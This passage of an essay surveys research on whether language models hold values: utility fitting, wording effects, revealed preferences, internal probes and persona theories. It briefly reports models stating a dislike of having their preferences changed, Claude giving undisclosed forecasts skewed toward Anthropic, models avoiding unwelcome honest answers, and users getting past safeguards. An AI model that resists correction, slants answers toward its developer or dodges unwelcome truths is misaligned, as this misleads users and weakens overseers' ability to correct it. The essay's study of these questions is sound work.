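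There is also some evidence here of tracking value, since Claude tended to support users who cared about building a community and to resist those who expressed moral nihilism. The evidence would be stronger if Claude had not judged its own answers, although human reviewers of a sample thought the labels were accurate 98.8% of the time. The cases of resistance are the most useful evidence about valuing. When Claude supported a user, the same value appeared on both sides of the conversation 20.1% of the time, which could be agreement or politeness. When it strongly resisted, this happened only 1.2% of the time, so it was less likely to be repeating the user's values. But acting on a moral standard does not show that Claude endorses it, as was also true of the game-playing agents that had an artificial conscience.

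### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) reach a much stronger conclusion in *Utility Engineering*, that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense". They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They asked 23 models which of two events they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options.

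A model doesn't always give the same answer, so they gave each event an average utility, μ, and a variance, σ², that represents how much its utility fluctuates. The formula for the chance of choosing x over y is:

probability of choosing x = Φ((μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>) / √(σ<sub>x</sub>² + σ<sub>y</sub>²))

Here Φ gives the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a given number. Suppose a parrot has an average utility of 1, a kayak has 0, and each has a variance of 0.5. The number in the brackets is then 1, and the model is predicted to choose the parrot about 84% of the time. If one set of averages and variances predicts nearly all of a model's choices, the choices are coherent.

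The fit improved as models got larger. The largest models also had circular preferences in fewer than 1% of sets of three events, compared with the 25% that random choice would produce. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire in a museum, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. Larger models also tended to dislike futures in which their strongest preferences had reversed, as one would expect of something that maximises a fixed objective. However, they only stated this preference and did nothing to resist a change.

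Coherent choices are not enough to show that a language model values anything. A program that always picks the option that comes first in the alphabet would also choose coherently. Its preferences would never form a cycle, and a utility function would fit them perfectly, but its choices would not depend on what the options mean.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, devised a test that the alphabetical program would fail. They took events from the earlier study and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. A ladder of this kind might run from a drug that slightly eases a child's pain to one that completely cures her. If a model prefers the weaker drug to a free holiday, it should also prefer the cure to the holiday. Ajayi and colleagues compared 100 ladders with 30 other events each, and counted how often the model's preference for the ladder's event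 never fell as the event improved. They tested three sizes of GPT-5.4, with and without time to reason before answering:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped every model, but larger models did not consistently do better. The test is strict, since a single small dip in preference counts as a failure. But a model that preferred the holiday to every version of the drug would still pass, because its preference would never fall. This makes the percentages hard to interpret on their own. The improvement from reasoning is easier to interpret, and it resembles what happens when people stop to think.

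The ladders test whether a model tracks value by measuring whether its choices respond when something gets better. But even a perfect score would not show that the model values anything. A model that only predicted which event most people would choose would prefer the cure to the weaker drug every time, yet it might not care about the child.

### Answers that depend on the wording

Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that this result came from forcing the model to choose. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries on a four-point scale with no neutral option, and it favoured some countries over others. When they added a fifth option, "no preference", the model chose it in every comparison.

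The most obvious interpretation is that GPT-4o values all these lives equally, but it could instead have a preference that shows only when it has to choose. A manager who says she has no preference between men and women still favors men if she hires the man whenever two candidates seem equally good. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that the model may deny such preferences if asked outright. The experiment doesn't settle which interpretation is right, but it does show that we shouldn't treat "ten lives for one" as a trade the model would make, because it declines to choose when allowed to.

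Khan and colleagues also gave five models a survey of opinions from around the world. They changed only the format, for example by listing the answers in reverse order or asking for a number instead of words. This often shifted the answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which is 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. Asking models to explain themselves before rating job applications changed many of the ratings too. Mazeika and colleagues, by contrast, found that GPT-4o's preferences stayed much the same when they translated the questions into other languages, added typing errors or relabelled the options. Some models kept answering "A" whichever event it stood for, but mostly when they had no clear preference. Averaging over both orders turned these answers into an even split.

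Khan and colleagues' results are a serious problem for using a single survey to decide which country's values a model shares, but less of a problem for the claim that models have values of some kind. People's survey answers also depend on order and wording, and the figure of 0.114 measures how much nations differ, not how much the same people would change their answers if someone reversed the options.

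Some of the evidence for inconsistency has little to do with values. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 answered mathematical problems consistently, but that when asked five times to match an emoji to each message, they varied their answers for over half of the messages. Several emojis usually suit a message, so even a person with firm principles might choose a different one on another day.

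People are also inconsistent about things that matter to them. A man may love his wife and, after an argument about the washing-up, say that he has never been happy with her. We still think he values her, because his attachment is a pattern in what he notices, feels and does over many years, and it can persist despite occasional lapses. But if he stopped caring about his younger daughter whenever someone mentioned his children in a different order, we would doubt that he had ever cared about her. A model's inconsistency is therefore some evidence against its having values, and stronger evidence when a trivial change causes the inconsistency and something important is at stake.

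### Whether stated values predict action

*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compares ten models with 47 people. All filled in a questionnaire about their values and then decided what to do in a range of situations. For both models and people, declared values only weakly matched the values in their decisions. This mismatch doesn't prove that the models have no values, since it would prove the same about most people. The people differed widely from one another, while the models' questionnaire answers were very similar, with correlations mostly between 0.85 and 1.

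A language model's trust ratings can differ greatly from its choices. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) found that most models gave human experts higher trust ratings than algorithms, but tended to choose the algorithm when they had to rely on one or the other. In the median case, a model was 2.62 times as likely to favour the human in its ratings as in its choices.

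A model's descriptions of itself may not be specific to that model. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) tests how well models describe their own behaviour. The match with a model's behaviour was 0.24 for its own answers and 0.35 for predictions from other models' answers about themselves. The second figure could be higher because combining many models' answers cancels out individual errors, but a model's answers also fitted its own behaviour only 0.02 better than they fitted the behaviour of other models. When a model writes that it cares about honesty, it may be giving a fair description of AI systems in general.

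This makes a model's self-reports weak evidence that it values something, but it isn't evidence that the model doesn't. As with Kubala's football fan, we may learn more from what a model does than from how it describes itself.

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose tasks and then do them. In one experiment, the models could choose a short version of a task or one twice as long, such as converting 20 temperatures or 40. Some tasks were tedious, like putting words in alphabetical order, and others were creative, like writing crossword clues. When tedious and creative tasks required the same amount of writing, the models usually chose the short version more often for the tedious ones. This tendency was stronger in more capable models.

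In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. Most of the questions came from Quora, a question-and-answer website. The researchers wrote others to call for the kind of writing that models had produced when free to write whatever they liked. Nearly every model preferred these questions to all the ordinary ones. Models also favoured questions on which they could be very helpful, which is some evidence that they track value. But they avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. Such questions were rated about 310 points lower on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players. With that difference, a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about one time in seven.

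If valuing is wanting, these results support the claim that the models value something, because the models choose reliably between tasks and then do what they have chosen. Wang and colleagues add that training does not easily explain many of the preferences, since developers often reward models for doing tedious work. But the preferences might come from the human writing that the models had already learned to predict, in which people complain about tedious work and avoid telling their friends unpleasant truths.

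It is also unclear what a model loses by choosing the longer task. Converting 20 more temperatures might take a clerk ten minutes that he would rather spend on something else, so we can infer from his choice what matters to him. The model may have nothing else to do. Wang and colleagues avoid this difficulty by using "preference" to mean only a disposition to choose one thing over another, but such a disposition falls far short of caring.

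Some of a model's preferences affect its answers to questions about other things. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that Claude models, when asked how likely an AI investment bubble was to burst, gave a lower probability if the user mentioned a possible investment in Anthropic than if the user mentioned one in OpenAI. Neither the answers nor the models' written reasoning acknowledged this. The paper defines values as preferences that reflect general principles, and doesn't claim that models pursue them robustly in other situations. The bias is evidence against the models embodying honesty, since a forecast shouldn't depend on who might benefit from it. It is also weak evidence that the models value Anthropic. A mother may show her attachment to her son by underestimating the risk that his restaurant will fail, even if she never mentions that attachment. But the models might instead associate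 Anthropic's name with success because of the text they were trained on.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) summarises research in which models' preferences matched their advice about donations and the requests they refused, but had mixed effects or none on how well they performed tasks. People usually try harder for a cause they care about, but developers want models to work equally carefully whatever their preferences, as a good surgeon does when operating on a patient she dislikes. Steady performance may therefore only show that the training worked.

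### Signals inside the network

Researchers can also look for values in a model's internal activity. Mazeika and colleagues trained a probe, a simple formula, to predict how much utility an event has for a model from the numbers the model computes internally while processing a description of the event. The predictions were more accurate for larger models. But a probe can detect information that the model never uses.

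*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) studies a signal in two models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. It tests whether the signal predicts which tasks the model will choose, whether the signal changes when the model's evaluation of a task changes, and whether altering the signal alters the choice. The third test is the most important because it shows whether the signal guides choice. The paper concludes that the signal represents the model's evaluations.

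*The Value Axis* (2026) has better evidence on whether such a signal can be wrong. It describes an internal signal that is higher for correct computer code than for code that someone has corrupted. Whether code works does not depend on the signal, so the signal can be wrong. Altering the signal directly changed how much confidence the model expressed and how often it went back to correct itself. These findings are good evidence that the model represents how well its work is going.

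The researchers then trained the model to prefer certain words by making the preferred answer in each pair of answers more likely. The signal rose for those words, although the training did not aim at the signal. A word is not good just because a researcher picked it, so the signal seems to follow whatever training has favoured, as the boat-racing agent's estimates did.

Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, come closest to testing whether anything matters to a model. They found patterns of internal activity that accompany states the model describes as good or bad. While the model was processing text about two meaningless "zones", they added a good or bad pattern to its activity for one of them. They then stopped adding it and asked the model to choose a zone. The model's choices depended on which pattern they had added, even though the visible text was identical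 in both cases.

This effect was almost absent in a model that had only learned to predict text, and emerged during training on preferences. Models with tools to alter their own activity regularly removed a bad pattern that the researchers had imposed, but did not tend to give themselves the good pattern.

The experiment shows that the model was not just repeating what people write about good and bad things. It is also evidence of a state with some of the functions of pleasure and pain in animals, since it marks something as good or bad and affects later choices. On an account that requires only the right pattern of responses, this is a small part of that pattern. A person who associates a café with bad news avoids it, but she may also be uneasy when she walks past and relieved when it closes. The models may also have removed the bad pattern because it disrupted their work, much as a computer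 program might delete a corrupted file. Berg and Kaiser leave open whether any experience accompanies these states.

All these signals could be less stable than they appear in short experiments. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) finds that internal signals connected with factual answers can shift during a conversation, and that this may happen more in larger models. The paper is about facts, so it doesn't show that signals of value shift too. But a researcher who finds a signal of value at the start of a conversation would need to check that it still means the same thing later on.

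### Whether the values belong to a character

Many researchers think that a language model learns from human writing to produce many characters, and that it plays one of them in conversation. Ajayi and colleagues explain that this idea began as a theory of models as role-players or simulators. If so, the helpful assistant would be a character, and its kindness would no more belong to the network than Lady Macbeth's ambition belonged to Shakespeare. Chai and Railton similarly hold that chatbots only simulate personality traits such as supportiveness in a shallow way, because they have no unified self, consciousness or feelings.

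Mazeika and colleagues' own study supports this reading. They had one model, Llama 3.3 70B, answer as various American politicians. The utilities it gave as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, compared with only 0.13 for Sanders and Donald Trump. The network could produce very different sets of preferences on request, and nobody would say that it held all of them. So when a model answers as itself, the coherence of its preferences is no reason to think that they belong to the network rather than to a character.

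A character that comes from an instruction may not last. In *VALUEFLOW* (2026), researchers instructed two models to be either strongly benevolent or strongly the opposite, then asked them 100 questions in a row. The answers gradually drifted towards neutral. The assistant character is different because developers train it into the network. Ajayi and colleagues cite a series of experiments suggesting that such personas correspond to stable states inside the model that influence many kinds of behaviour.

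The comparison with an actor is also misleading because an actor has values of his own, which explain why he took the part and what he would refuse to do on stage. He can play a murderer and still be gentle with his children. If the assistant were a part in this sense, something else would have to be playing it for its own reasons, and it is hard to find anything like that in a language model. Before further training, the network will continue a sermon or a ransom note with equal ease, and Berg and Kaiser found almost no connection between hidden valence and choice at that stage. This suggests there may be no other set of values behind the character.

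Suppose a thief on the run pretends to be a village priest. The police soon give up, but he stays for thirty years, and by the end he sits up all night with a dying widow when nobody would know if he went to bed. Surely the man himself cares about her, not just the character he plays. His kindness began as a performance but became his own, because it no longer depended on having a reason to perform. So the fact that a model's values began as a part it learned to play doesn't show that it lacks them.

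The thief, however, could feel fear, loneliness and shame long before he put on the collar, and he came to care about the widow through those feelings. If valuing requires conscious feeling, we have no comparable reason to think that the assistant could make the same change. If valuing requires only a stable pattern of attention, response and choice, the question is how far the assistant's pattern depends on someone asking for it. The evidence is mixed. The assistant sometimes resists when a user wants it to drop its standards, but an ingenious user can get round that resistance, and a simple instruction can make the same network answer as Donald Trump. The thief could also have imitated Trump, but he would have gone back to the widow afterwards without being asked, whereas the assistant may not return until someone starts a new conversation.

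For some purposes, it may not matter much whether the network or the character has values. Chai and Railton compare AI agents to companies, which can pursue goals, keep agreements and break the law although they have no unified mind and no moral emotions. A court can fine a company without deciding whether it feels guilty. This is a sensible way to think about regulating AI agents, but it doesn't settle whether they value anything. A shipping company that loses a vessel with all its crew can pay compensation and change its rules. Its employees may grieve for years, but few of us would say that the company grieves too.
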